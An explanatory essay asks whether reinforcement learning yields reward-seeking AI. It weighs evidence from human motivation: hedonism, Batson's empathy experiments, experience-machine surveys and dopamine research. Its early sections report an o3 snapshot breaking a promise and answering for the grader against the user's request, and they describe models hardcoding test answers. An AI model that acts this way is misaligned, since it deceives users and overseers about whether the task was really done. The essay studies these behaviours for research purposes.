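# Human motivation as evidence about reward-seeking AI

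## What is a reward-seeking agent, and why is human motivation used to argue about it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring process gives the result a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm changes the system so that well-scored behavior becomes more likely. Engineers have used the method to build game-playing programs and robots, and AI companies now use it in the later stages of training language models. This training might produce a reward-seeking agent, which is a system that pursues the reward itself and would, given the chance, take it without doing the work.

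Researchers disagree about how likely that outcome is, and both sides cite humans as evidence. The human brain also has a reward system, which shapes what a person learns from infancy onward. Most adults still seem to care about their children or their work for reasons beyond the reward they bring, but some people wreck their lives with drugs that act on the reward system.

### How reward changes a learner

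Take a robot whose job is to pick up trash. Its policy is the learned rule that turns situations into actions, in modern AI usually a neural network whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Suppose that early in training the robot, faced with an empty can, picks it up 20% of the time and drives past 80% of the time. One day it picks up the can and a person presses a button that records a reward of 1. A policy gradient method, the family of algorithms at the center of this debate, then applies a rule of this form:

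new θ = old θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, R for the reward and α for a step size that the engineers choose. The last term is the direction of parameter change that makes the action just taken (a) more probable in that situation (s). In the simplest case, with one parameter and a step size of 1, a reward of 1 raises the robot's chance of picking up the next can from 20% to about 36%. A reward of 2 would raise it to about 55%, and a reward of zero would leave it unchanged.

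In this formula, R only scales the change, and the network need not receive it as an input. If designers do supply it, the network may learn to track it, so the same training method can produce networks that track reward and networks that don't. Suppose there are two levers and only the left one gives a reward. A network that doesn't receive its past rewards as input learns to pull left, and after training stops it will keep pulling left even if the reward moves to the right lever. A network that does receive them can learn during training to switch levers after a few failures, and can still do so once its parameters are frozen.

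Real tasks involve many steps, and the reward often comes at the end. Credit assignment is the process of determining which earlier steps a reward strengthens. The simplest policy gradient methods strengthen every step that preceded the reward and rely on thousands of repetitions to average out the effects of irrelevant steps. Most practical versions also subtract the expected reward, so an action becomes more likely only when the result is better than expected. Many neuroscientists think the brain computes something similar, called a reward prediction error.

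Reinforcement learning for a language model starts from a network already pretrained to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing. Pretraining teaches the network grammar, facts and a good deal about how people reason. In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program, another model or a person) typically scores a whole answer, and the algorithm makes all the words of a high-scoring answer somewhat more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the variant in which human preferences supply the training signal. Unlike a trash robot that starts with a blank network and no concept of reward, a language model has already been trained on text about reward and reinforcement learning.

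### When an agent counts as seeking reward

Every successfully trained system collects a lot of reward, so collecting it doesn't show that a system seeks reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) proposed calling a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. This definition concerns only behavior, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward or internally searching for ways to get more. For a public prediction in 2025, Turner defined "reliably" as more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.

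The phrase "maximize reward" is still ambiguous. A comment on *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a 2023 reply to Turner, separates two readings. An AI might try to bring about whatever its reward function scores highly, such as clean floors. Or it might try to raise the score itself, in which case hacking the scoring process would work as well as cleaning the floor. Turner's definition describes the second kind of AI.

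A newer definition, from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, treats reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. This degree can vary with the setting, so a model might think about graders on coding problems but never in ordinary chat. To measure it, the team, from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. A late snapshot of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents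 implied that the grader rewards completion and 9% when they implied that it rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

That is good evidence that o3's behavior came to depend more on beliefs about the grader as reinforcement learning went on. It is weaker evidence of reward optimization in Turner's sense, because in the 87% case the reward and the task favored the same action, and only honesty counted against it. Another transcript comes closer, in which the user asked for an odd number, a block of data revealed that the grader would reward an even one, and the model gave an even one. Højmark and colleagues picked that transcript as an illustration, so it cannot show how common the behavior is. On tests designed to provoke this kind of conflict, the two o3 snapshots took the action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42% of transcripts, which is a large share but well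 below Turner's 70%.

Neither definition depends on why the agent wants the reward. It may want reward for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking) or as a means to something else (instrumental reward-seeking). The 2023 reply to Turner includes a thought experiment that fits instrumental reward-seeking. Aliens hold a person captive and train them to predict alien text, performing brain surgery after each wrong answer. One day an instructor leaves the answer key in view, and the captive starts copying from it. The captive now scores very well, but cares about the scores only as a way to avoid more surgery.

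### Gaming the test is a different thing

Much of the public evidence about misbehaving models concerns specification gaming rather than reward-seeking. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to satisfy the test that scores its work. For example, a programmer asks a model for a function that sorts lists, and the model writes code that recognizes the lists in the automatic tests and prints the right answer for each. The function passes the tests but can't sort any other list. A clear case of reward-seeking would be a model that ignored the sorting problem and rewrote the scoring program to always return the largest possible number.

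Since 2016 researchers have used "reward hacking" for both specification gaming and pursuit of the reward signal itself, and by 2025 many readers took the frequent reports of models cheating on tests as proof that Turner's 2022 essay was wrong. Turner replied that year that the essay was about the reward signal and that nearly all the observed cheating was specification gaming. That reply is reasonable, since a model that memorizes test answers may have learned only to make code pass tests, much as a trash robot learns to put cans in the bin. But a reward-seeker would cheat in the same way, so the behavior alone cannot show that a model is not seeking reward.

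A model's written reasoning does not settle whether it is seeking reward, either. Turner pointed out that when a model writes that some step will get it a higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating the way AIs talk in its training text. It may also want the reward for some further purpose, or for its own sake. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues changed their models' beliefs and observed how the models behaved.

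### The pizza example

Turner doubts that training produces reward-seekers and argues from a human example. Someone goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite tastes good, which triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment reinforces whatever led to the bite. That includes the thoughts that seeing these friends would be fun and that the pizza shop was close by, the habit of reaching for the wallet at the register, and the hunger and habit that brought the slice to the mouth. All of these become a little more likely in similar situations, so the person is slightly more disposed to meet friends and to go back to that shop. The person did not think about reward along the way, so credit assignment had no such thought to strengthen.

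Suppose the person instead walks to the shop thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding." When eating the pizza brings reward, credit assignment strengthens that thought about reward. On Turner's account, enough repetitions would lead the person to drift toward caring about reward itself. The drift would not be purely toward reward, since the person must also have thought about streets and menus to get the pizza.

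So the story supports the claim that reward produces reward-seeking if the agent already has thoughts about reward that can be strengthened. Turner saw no more reason to expect a robot with a blank network to think about reward than about the color of the walls. He later accepted that pretraining weakens this comparison.

In a footnote to the essay, Turner guessed that most people who didn't badly need a meal would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. By a literal reading of Turner's own test, that looks like reward-seeking, at least about pizza. One possible reply is that pleasure is not the brain's reward signal, and Turner doubted that the two are the same. Another reply, which seems closer to ordinary experience, is that people are reward-seeking about some things but not others. For example, few parents would give up a child in exchange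 for the feeling of having one.

Turner's best-established point is that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning guarantees that a trained system will want reward. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favorably, accepted this but still thought various forms of reward-seeking very likely. Turner thought the point worth pressing because prominent researchers seemed to deny it. One was the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, whose workshop slides Turner read as saying that trained policies maximize reward by default. Another commenter suspected that the two had misunderstood each other, and that Bengio had meant only that the training process searches for high-scoring policies. That is true, but it doesn't settle what the policies themselves pursue.

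### Two analogies with people

Writers who appeal to humans in this debate may have either of two analogies in mind, which Pope (2022) compares in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*. In the evolution analogy, natural selection is the trainer and genetic fitness is what it scores. In the lifetime analogy, the brain's reward system is the trainer, and it shapes one person's values between birth and adulthood. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, drawing on the work of the researcher Steven Byrnes, describes the brain in a way that fits the lifetime analogy, with one part that learns from experience and another, mostly hardwired, that supplies the reward signals steering that learning.

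| | Evolution analogy | Lifetime analogy | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Natural selection | The brain's reward system | The learning algorithm and grader |
| What it scores | Genetic fitness | Food, pain, company and so on | Answers or actions |
| What it changes | Genes | Connections in one brain | Parameters of one network |
| A "reward-seeker" would be | A person who aims at fitness | A person who aims at the brain's reward signal | A model that aims at its reward |

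Confusing the evolution analogy with the lifetime analogy causes trouble because the same fact can support opposite conclusions. A couple who use contraception are ignoring what evolution selected for, so under the evolution analogy they look like trained systems that never adopted their trainer's target. Under the lifetime analogy, they are having sex, which the brain rewards, while avoiding pregnancy, and this looks more like pursuit of reward.

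Pope argued that the lifetime analogy deserves far more weight than the evolution analogy. Natural selection acts on genes, which build a brain that then learns, whereas AI training adjusts the network directly, as experience adjusts a brain. There are also billions of human lives to learn from, but only one human evolution. Pope gives the example of a button that would flood a person's reward system but kill a beloved relative. Most people would not press it, in large part because the relative would die. The example therefore shows that people want things other than reward, but not how highly reward ranks among their wants.

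### The arguments in premises

The argument from people against reward-seeking AI, assembled mainly from Turner and Pope, runs as follows.

A1. People acquire their values partly through reinforcement learning: a reward signal in the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it.

A2. Most adults do not have that signal, or the pleasure that goes with it, as their main aim.

In any learner, reward strengthens whatever the learner was already thinking and doing, and those thoughts and actions mostly concern the world.

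A4. AI systems trained by reinforcement learning resemble people in the respects that A3 depends on.

Therefore reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce AI systems whose main aim is reward.

Some of its defenders also argue by analogy with evolution that selection for reward need not produce agents that seek reward, since selection for fitness did not produce organisms that seek fitness.

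The argument from people for reward-seeking AI starts from the same place.

F1. People acquire their values partly through reinforcement learning (the same claim as A1).

F2. For some people, reward or a close stand-in for it, such as a drug or a grade, is a main aim. Many more people give it some weight.

F3. Most people don't seek reward itself, for reasons specific to their situation. They learn what they love long before they learn that they have a reward system, they can seldom access that system directly, and experience shapes their behavior only loosely.

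F4. AI systems, and language models above all, lack some or all of these restraints.

Therefore reinforcement learning is more likely to produce reward-seeking in AI systems than it has been in people.

A2 and F2 can both be true, since one is about most people and the other about some. But A3 and F3 are competing explanations of the same restraint, and which one is right determines which resemblances between brains and networks matter. The conclusions are also partly compatible. Turner expected capable trained agents to care about reward as a secondary, weaker value, and the argument for reward-seeking requires only that such agents be more likely to seek reward than people are.

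A more radical objection, to A2, is that people do aim at reward but are bad at it. On this view, they misjudge what will please them, and they refuse Pope's button because the grief they imagine outweighs the bliss they imagine. If that is right, a more capable agent would pursue reward more consistently, and ordinary human devotion to children or causes would be no evidence against reward-seeking. This view is closely related to psychological hedonism, the claim that all human action ultimately aims at the agent's own pleasure or freedom from pain.

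## Do people ultimately want only pleasure?

Psychological hedonism is a claim about what people ultimately aim at, while ethical hedonism is the claim that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Someone could accept one and reject the other. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham asserted both in the first two sentences of a 1789 book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally accept the much weaker psychological claim that the wish for pleasure has some influence on what people do, but find little use for it.

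If psychological hedonism is true, premise A2, that reward or pleasure is not most adults' main aim, is false. But refuting hedonism would not establish A2. Hedonism is a claim about every act, so a single act done purely for someone else's sake would refute it, even if pleasure were most people's main aim the rest of the time. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly argued about pleasure rather than the brain's reward signal.

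### The case for hedonism

Hedonists accept that people want food, fame and healthy children, but deny that anyone wants these things for their own sake. A desire is basic if a person wants something regardless of what else it might bring about. The desire for a dentist's appointment is not basic, because it depends on the thought that the dentist will stop a toothache. Hedonists hold that the only basic desires are for one's own pleasure and an end to one's own pain, and that people want everything else only because they think it will lead to one of these.

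Hedonists have an answer to almost any example of self-sacrifice. In-Mind's article *Altruism* discusses soldiers who dive on a grenade to save their comrades. They may want to escape the guilt of letting the others die, or hope for admiration or a reward in an afterlife. They may also not realize that the act will kill them.

Hedonism is also simple, since it explains all behavior with one kind of motive. But the same argument could support a theory based on another motive, such as survival or self-improvement, because a determined theorist can find a survival motive behind any act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the worry that no evidence could count against hedonism. Suppose someone must choose between wrestling practice that will hurt their knees and an evening at home with a plate of linguine. A hedonist can explain staying home by the pleasure of eating the linguine,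 and going to practice by the pride the person expects to feel afterward.

The philosopher Matthew Silverstein made a more promising case for hedonism in 2000, arguing that pleasure determines how all our desires form, a view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses. But hedonism could be false even if he is right about how desires form. A child who enjoys a grandfather's stories may grow to love him, and years later may want him to be comfortable in the hospital, even if visiting him brings no pleasure. Pleasure would then have produced the desire, but the desire would be for the grandfather's comfort. So evidence that pleasure shapes people's wants supports premise A1, that people acquire their values partly through reinforcement, and does not count against A2.

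### Butler's stone and Lincoln's pigs

Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop, argued against hedonism in the 1720s. He said that eating food is pleasant and swallowing a stone is not because people have an appetite for food and none for stones. On this account, pleasure comes from getting something one already wanted, so some wants must be for things other than pleasure. Butler's examples included the desires for esteem and knowledge, and David Hume later added hunger, vengeance and the wish for another person's happiness. Vengeance is a persuasive case, since hurting an enemy pleases only someone who already wanted the enemy hurt.

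The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the argument a modern form in *Psychological Egoism* (1958). He retold a story in which Abraham Lincoln told a fellow coach passenger that all people act from selfishness, then stopped the coach to rescue some piglets from drowning. Lincoln insisted that this was selfish too, because he would have had no peace of mind if he had left them. Feinberg replied that if Lincoln had cared only about his peace of mind, and not about the piglets, it would be hard to see how saving them could have given him any. Feinberg also argued that satisfaction is presumably the satisfaction of some desire, so people who desired only satisfaction would have nothing to be satisfied by.

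The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who were not hedonists themselves, answered both arguments in their 1998 book *Unto Others*. They considered a person who wants food, eats, and feels pleasure. Butler may be right that the pleasure depends on the wanting, but that leaves open why the person wanted food. A hedonist can say that an earlier desire for pleasure produced the desire for food. Some pleasures also don't depend on a desire. The smell from a bakery can please a passerby who wasn't wanting anything, and a hedonist can use pleasures like that to answer Feinberg's questions. Butler and Feinberg made hedonism look less natural, but they did not refute it.

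### Would evolution have built a hedonist parent?

Sober and Wilson thought that psychological experiments had not settled whether people ultimately want only pleasure, so they turned to evolution. A purely hedonistic parent who notices that their child is in danger helps because they feel bad and believe that helping will end the feeling. A parent with a basic desire for the child's safety only has to notice the danger. The hedonistic motive can fail in more ways, since the parent might not feel bad enough or might find a quicker way to feel better, such as walking away. Sober and Wilson argued that natural selection would favor the more reliable arrangement, and that a parent with both motives would do better than a pure hedonist because either motive could work when the other failed.

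Stich, in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, found none of Sober and Wilson's evolutionary arguments convincing. The reliability argument assumes that experience could overturn a hedonistic parent's belief that helping will bring relief. If evolution had instead made that belief fixed and isolated it from the parent's other reasoning, the hedonistic parent might be just as dependable. Since nobody knows which arrangements were available to natural selection, the argument only modestly supports the claim that parents have a basic desire for their children's welfare.

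Even if Sober and Wilson are right, their argument gives only weak support for optimism about AI. It would mean that parents care about their children partly because genes supplied the desire, whereas under premise A3 such desires come from learning, in which reward mostly strengthens thoughts about the world. If genes explain parental love, then parental love is not evidence for A3, and it gives less reason to expect a trained network to develop similar desires.

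### Batson's experiments on empathy and escape

Experiments can test explanations like Lincoln's, that he saved the piglets to spare himself distress. The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades testing whether people help others for this reason. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), an essay for the National Humanities Center, Batson called the view that people help out of self-interest the orthodox one in Western thought. The alternative, the empathy-altruism hypothesis, is that people who feel sympathy or tenderness for someone in need want that person's welfare as an end in itself.

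Distress and altruism predict different behavior when an onlooker can easily leave. Someone who only wants their own distress to stop should leave, but someone who wants the other person's suffering to stop should help anyway, because leaving would not end that suffering.

Batson, Duncan and colleagues used this difference in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). They had 44 female students watch a young woman called Elaine receive electric shocks, apparently over closed-circuit television. Elaine was an actor in a recording. After two rounds she appeared very upset and said a childhood accident had left her afraid of shocks. An experimenter then asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place. Half the students expected to leave after the second round, and the other half to watch all ten. To vary empathy, the team showed each student a questionnaire in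 which Elaine's values and interests were either close to the student's own or very different. The table gives the share in each group of 11 who agreed to trade places.

| | Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 18% | 91% |
| Had to keep watching | 64% | 82% |

Low-empathy students mostly left when they could, as the distress explanation predicts, but high-empathy students mostly volunteered for the shocks whether or not they could leave.

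Critics proposed other selfish motives that leaving would not satisfy. One proposal was that empathy makes people look forward to sharing the sufferer's relief. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments on this idea. In two of them, participants learned that a person in need had a 20, 50 or 80% chance of improvement, then could choose to hear an update on that person. If they wanted to share the person's joy, they should have chosen the update more often when improvement was more likely, but the results did not fit that prediction. Batson and Shaw (1991) reviewed the tests to that date in *Evidence for Altruism* and called the support for their hypothesis impressive.

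Robert Cialdini and colleagues raised a different objection in 1997. Conditions that create empathy also make people see the other person as overlapping with themselves, and in three studies empathy no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers accounted for this sense of oneness. Batson's group published experiments against the idea the same year. Even if Cialdini was right, the finding would give hedonism little support. People who help Elaine because they see her as part of themselves may not be selfless, but they still want her shocks to stop, which is different from wanting a pleasant feeling.

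Sober and Wilson's objection is a stronger defense of hedonism. A student who could leave the room would still remember the person in need, and so may help to avoid feeling bad later. Batson answered in *Unto Others: A service... and a Disservice* (2000) that earlier experiments had already ruled out the selfish explanations Sober and Wilson offered. Stocks, Lishner and Decker later tested the memory explanation more directly, in *Altruism or Psychological Escape?* (2009), by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget the person in need. Among these participants, those who felt high empathy still tended to help.

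A hedonist can keep proposing new selfish motives, but each has to explain why people still help when the experiment is designed so that helping would not serve the previous motive. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people sometimes want another person's welfare for its own sake, though the 1981 groups were very small. They are much weaker evidence about A2, because a student who takes a few shocks for Elaine may still pursue pleasure for most of her life.

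### The experience machine

A thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick is more relevant to people's main aim because it concerns a whole life. In it, a machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. While connected, you won't remember that a machine is producing them. Other people can have machines too, so nobody needs you to stay behind. You connect for two years at a time in Nozick's 1974 version and for life in his 1989 version, and someone who wanted only pleasure would accept either offer.

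Philosophers have mostly used the machine to argue against hedonism about well-being, the theory that a life is good for the person living it only to the extent that it feels good. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. Not all of their reasons count against hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Another 9% said roughly that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a worry about their own feelings.

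People might also refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have. Psychologists call this preference status quo bias when it is irrational. To test for it, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). As The Chronicle of Higher Education described his scenario, a stranger comes to your door, explains that your entire life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. In one version your real life is in a maximum-security prison, in another you are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and a third doesn't describe your real life.

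Weijers tried to remove the bias by having the students advise a stranger who had already spent half of his life in a machine, so that neither option was the status quo. In later surveys of American online workers, reported in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers asked people what they would choose for themselves, and told one group that all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own.

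| Scenario | Respondents | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 version (Weijers) | 79 students | 16% |
| Already connected, real life in prison (De Brigard) | 24 students | 88% |
| Already connected, real life rich in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 students | 50% |
| Already connected, real life not described (De Brigard) | 24 students | 46% |
| Advice to a stranger, half his life in a machine (Weijers) | 77 students | 55% |
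| Own choice, updated version (Weijers) | 140 online workers | 42% |
| Own choice, family and friends in their own machines (Weijers) | 101 online workers | 68% |

The prison result is the most dramatic, but it is the weakest evidence because wanting to avoid prison is enough reason to stay connected. The other two reversals are better evidence. If people cared about reality as much as the original survey suggests, most of De Brigard's students would have unplugged, but only about half did. With only 24 students in a group, however, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70%. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion to status quo bias as an explanation.

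In Weijers's figures, support for the machine rose by 40 percentage points between Nozick's version and the advice to a stranger. Cleaning up distracting details accounted for 16 of those points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality for another 12. Only the last change isolates status quo bias, although choosing for a stranger probably weakens it too. So the bias explains roughly 12 to 24 points of the shift, which is a lot but not most of the 84% who originally rejected the machine.

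Philosophical training does not seem to protect against these problems. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2019) tested whether professional philosophers respond more consistently than laypeople and found evidence that they do not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople who chose reality had misread or resisted the scenario.

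### What the refusals show about motives

Status quo bias weakens Nozick's case that people value reality for its own sake, but it does not save psychological hedonism, because attachment to one's present life is not a desire for pleasure. A person who wanted only pleasure would choose the more pleasant life whether they started inside or outside the experience machine. A hedonist can still say that people refuse the machine to avoid the immediate pain of thinking about leaving their families. This may be partly right, but it would mean that people give up a lifetime of bliss for short-term comfort.

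In both versions of Weijers's 2018 survey about family and friends, the machine supplied improved copies of the people the respondent loved. Yet support for the machine rose from 42% to 68% when the real people were no longer available outside it. This suggests that many people who refuse the machine want the company of particular people and would not be satisfied by a perfect imitation. An experiment in *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) fits this reading. Only 29% of participants would enter a machine, but 53% would take a pill that produced similar pleasure and left them in the real world.

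For A2, the surveys are less reassuring than the textbook version of the thought experiment, because a large minority of people, and in some versions a majority, favor simulated happiness. That supports premise F2, that pleasure is a main aim for some people and matters to many more. But in 2018 Weijers asked respondents what would be best for them personally, and told them to ignore the effect on their families. A parent might judge the machine best for themselves and still refuse it for their children's sake. The survey therefore leaves out some of the motives that matter most for A2, and probably overstates how many people would plug in.

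### Choosing the less happy option

Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues asked about more ordinary decisions in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). They surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, Cornell students and a national telephone sample. In one question, respondents compared a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night with one paying $140,000 that allowed six. They reported which job they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

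People's choices matched their predictions of what would make them happier 83% of the time. Hedonism and Butler's view both predict this, since people who want something for its own sake usually expect to be happy when they get it. The mismatches are more informative. In the question about jobs, more people chose the higher salary than expected it to make them happier. Across the scenarios, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status helped explain choices even after the researchers accounted for expected happiness.

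This is useful evidence for A2 because the respondents picked one option while predicting that the other would make them happier, so they weren't simply choosing what they thought would please them most. But the choices were hypothetical, and happiness over a lifetime is broader than pleasure. Choices also matched predicted happiness at a high rate, so expected happiness could be an important aim for most people, even if it isn't their only one.

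### Pizza without the pizza

Turner conceded that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza over the pizza itself, which is a guess but a plausible one. Turner reasoned that if people simply wanted to have eaten pizza, they would choose the pizza, so they are usually motivated, at least weakly, by how things feel.

People can want some things mainly for pleasure even though most would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine, which simulates whatever experiences they would enjoy. Someone who isn't hungry wants pizza mostly for the taste, but people value a friend mostly for the actual person, not for the pleasure of their company.

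It supports F2 and gives some reason to doubt A3. On Turner's account of learning, many evenings of pizza with friends should leave a person wanting pizza and company. If the person would give up the pizza and keep the pleasure, then learning has somehow made the pleasure itself a target. Defenders of A3 can reply that people about to eat pizza often think about how good it will taste, so reward can strengthen that thought. But then A3 is reassuring only about learners that seldom think about reward while earning it, and people often think about coming pleasures.

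## What does the brain's reward signal encode?

For a trash robot, reward is the number that reaches the learning algorithm when someone presses the button. Nothing in a person corresponds to that number as neatly, because a reward such as food has several effects. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) lists effects on learning, approach, choice and emotion. Different brain systems may produce these effects. So the claim that people do or don't seek reward could be about the brain's built-in response to sugar, the release of dopamine, or the feeling of pleasure.

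### Learning from errors in prediction

The leading theory of dopamine comes from an algorithm called temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology in the early 1980s. The algorithm keeps a value function, an estimate of how much reward is still to come from each situation. It doesn't wait for the final outcome to correct this estimate. At every step it computes an error:

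error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the estimate for the current situation, and V(next) is the estimate for the next one. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm then changes V(now) by a fraction of the error, and that fraction is the learning rate.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. The learning rate is 0.1, γ is 1, and the light comes without warning, so the moments before it keep a value of 0. On the first trial, the light also has a value of 0 and produces no error. The juice produces an error of 1, because the monkey predicted no reward, and the value of the light rises to 0.1. On the second trial, the light produces an error of 0.1, because the monkey now expects 0.1 more reward than it did before the light. The juice then produces an error of 0.9, which adds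 another 0.09 to the value of the light.

| Trial | Value of the light before the trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 31 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The drop of juice stays the same, but the error moves from the juice to the light. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error at the time it was expected is about −1.

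The rule also explains an odd result from older experiments on rats. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns almost nothing about a sound that is later played with the light before the food arrives. The light already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error from which the rat could learn about the sound.

### The dopamine recordings

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) argued that dopamine neurons encode this error. Dopamine is a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release across large areas of the brain. Schultz's laboratory had recorded single dopamine neurons while monkeys learned to earn juice by touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the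 juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate dropped well below its usual level when the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

That drop is the most persuasive part of the evidence. Nothing happened at that moment for the neurons to respond to, so the brain must have been tracking when the juice was due. The burst also returned when the juice came half a second early or late.

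The responses appeared in 55 to 80% of the neurons and were much the same for a morsel of apple as for a drop of juice. The signal therefore carries an amount but doesn't identify the reward. As Schultz and colleagues pointed out, a learner with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty, so other parts of the brain probably keep track of what the reward was.

### Why a prediction error makes a poor goal

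On this theory, dopamine corresponds to the whole error in the equation, and r is only one of the inputs. Schultz and colleagues noted that the brain would need a separate measure of reward to feed into the dopamine neurons. The closest thing in a person to the R of a policy gradient method is therefore an earlier signal, such as the brain's response to sugar on the tongue. Dopamine is more like R minus the expected reward.

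A prediction error would be a strange thing to pursue for its own sake. Once an animal's predictions are correct, the average error is zero, however good or bad its life is. A monkey that always gets and expects one drop of juice has the same average error as a monkey that always gets and expects a hundred. To keep the error high, an agent would have to keep its expectations too low, for example by repeatedly forgetting that it has food at home.

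If the predictions never changed, pursuing the error would lead to the same choices as pursuing the reward. In the table, the two errors add up to 1 on every trial, the size of the reward. The goals differ because an agent that wanted errors would also have a reason to interfere with its own learning.

An animal can also use the error to make choices without wanting the error itself. Schultz and colleagues describe a simple rule that reproduces how bees forage on flowers with unpredictable amounts of nectar. The bee repeats an action while the error is positive, and otherwise picks a new action at random. This leads the bee to good flowers even if it doesn't know it has the signal.

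The fact that people don't live for dopamine is therefore a weak argument against reward-seeking AI. People may ignore dopamine only because it signals a prediction error, which is a bad goal, and a learner could still come to want the reward r itself. People's refusal of primary rewards or pleasure is better evidence for A2, and many did refuse when Weijers offered them a hypothetical experience machine.

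### Wanting and liking

Dopamine is also distinct from pleasure. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the 1990s that partly separate brain systems produce the pull toward a reward, which they call wanting, and the pleasure of it, which they call liking.

Their best-known evidence comes from using a toxin to remove nearly all the dopamine from the parts of rats' brains that matter most for reward. The rats stopped eating and would have starved next to their food without tube feeding. But when the researchers put sugar water into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as healthy rats do, and they still gaped at bitter liquids. Human babies make similar faces. Other researchers working with Berridge studied mice with a mutation that leaves extra dopamine in the brain. These mice ran faster than normal mice toward a sweet treat, but didn't lick their lips more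 than normal mice when they tasted it.

The lip-licking can't prove that a rat enjoys sugar, because rats still make these faces after losing the connection between the brainstem and the higher parts of the brain. But studies of people also suggest that dopamine affects craving more than pleasure. When researchers lowered volunteers' dopamine, stimulant drugs provoked less craving but usually gave much the same high.

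In 1993, Robinson and Berridge used the distinction to explain addiction. They proposed that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as a pipe or a street corner. Wanting then grows while liking stays the same or fades, which would explain why some people keep taking a drug they say they no longer enjoy. A hedonist can reply that they take it to relieve the craving, but that relief depends on already having the craving, much as Butler said the pleasure of eating depends on an appetite for food.

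Berridge and Robinson proposed that dopamine produces wanting, as a rival to the theory that dopamine drives learning. One argument for their view is that wanting can change without any new learning. In *Where does value come from?*, the psychologists Juechems and Summerfield cite evidence that animals approach food faster as soon as they are hungrier, whatever their earlier training. The simplest temporal-difference learner would have to eat the food while hungry before its estimate of the food's value changed.

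Experiments led by Pan instead support the view that dopamine teaches. Stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of reward was enough to make animals seek the reward, but stimulating them in place of the cue was not. Both views may be partly right, because the dopamine-depleted rats had lost their steady background level of dopamine as well as the brief bursts, whereas Pan's team only added bursts. Dopamine could teach through its bursts and drive behavior through its background level, though the evidence doesn't fully fit that division.

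In *The Pursuit of Value*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx argues that identifying pleasure with the brain's reward signals is empirically implausible. If so, Turner's guess that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza over the pizza itself is evidence about pleasure, and only indirect evidence about whether people seek the signal that trains them.

### Is dopamine a prediction error at all?

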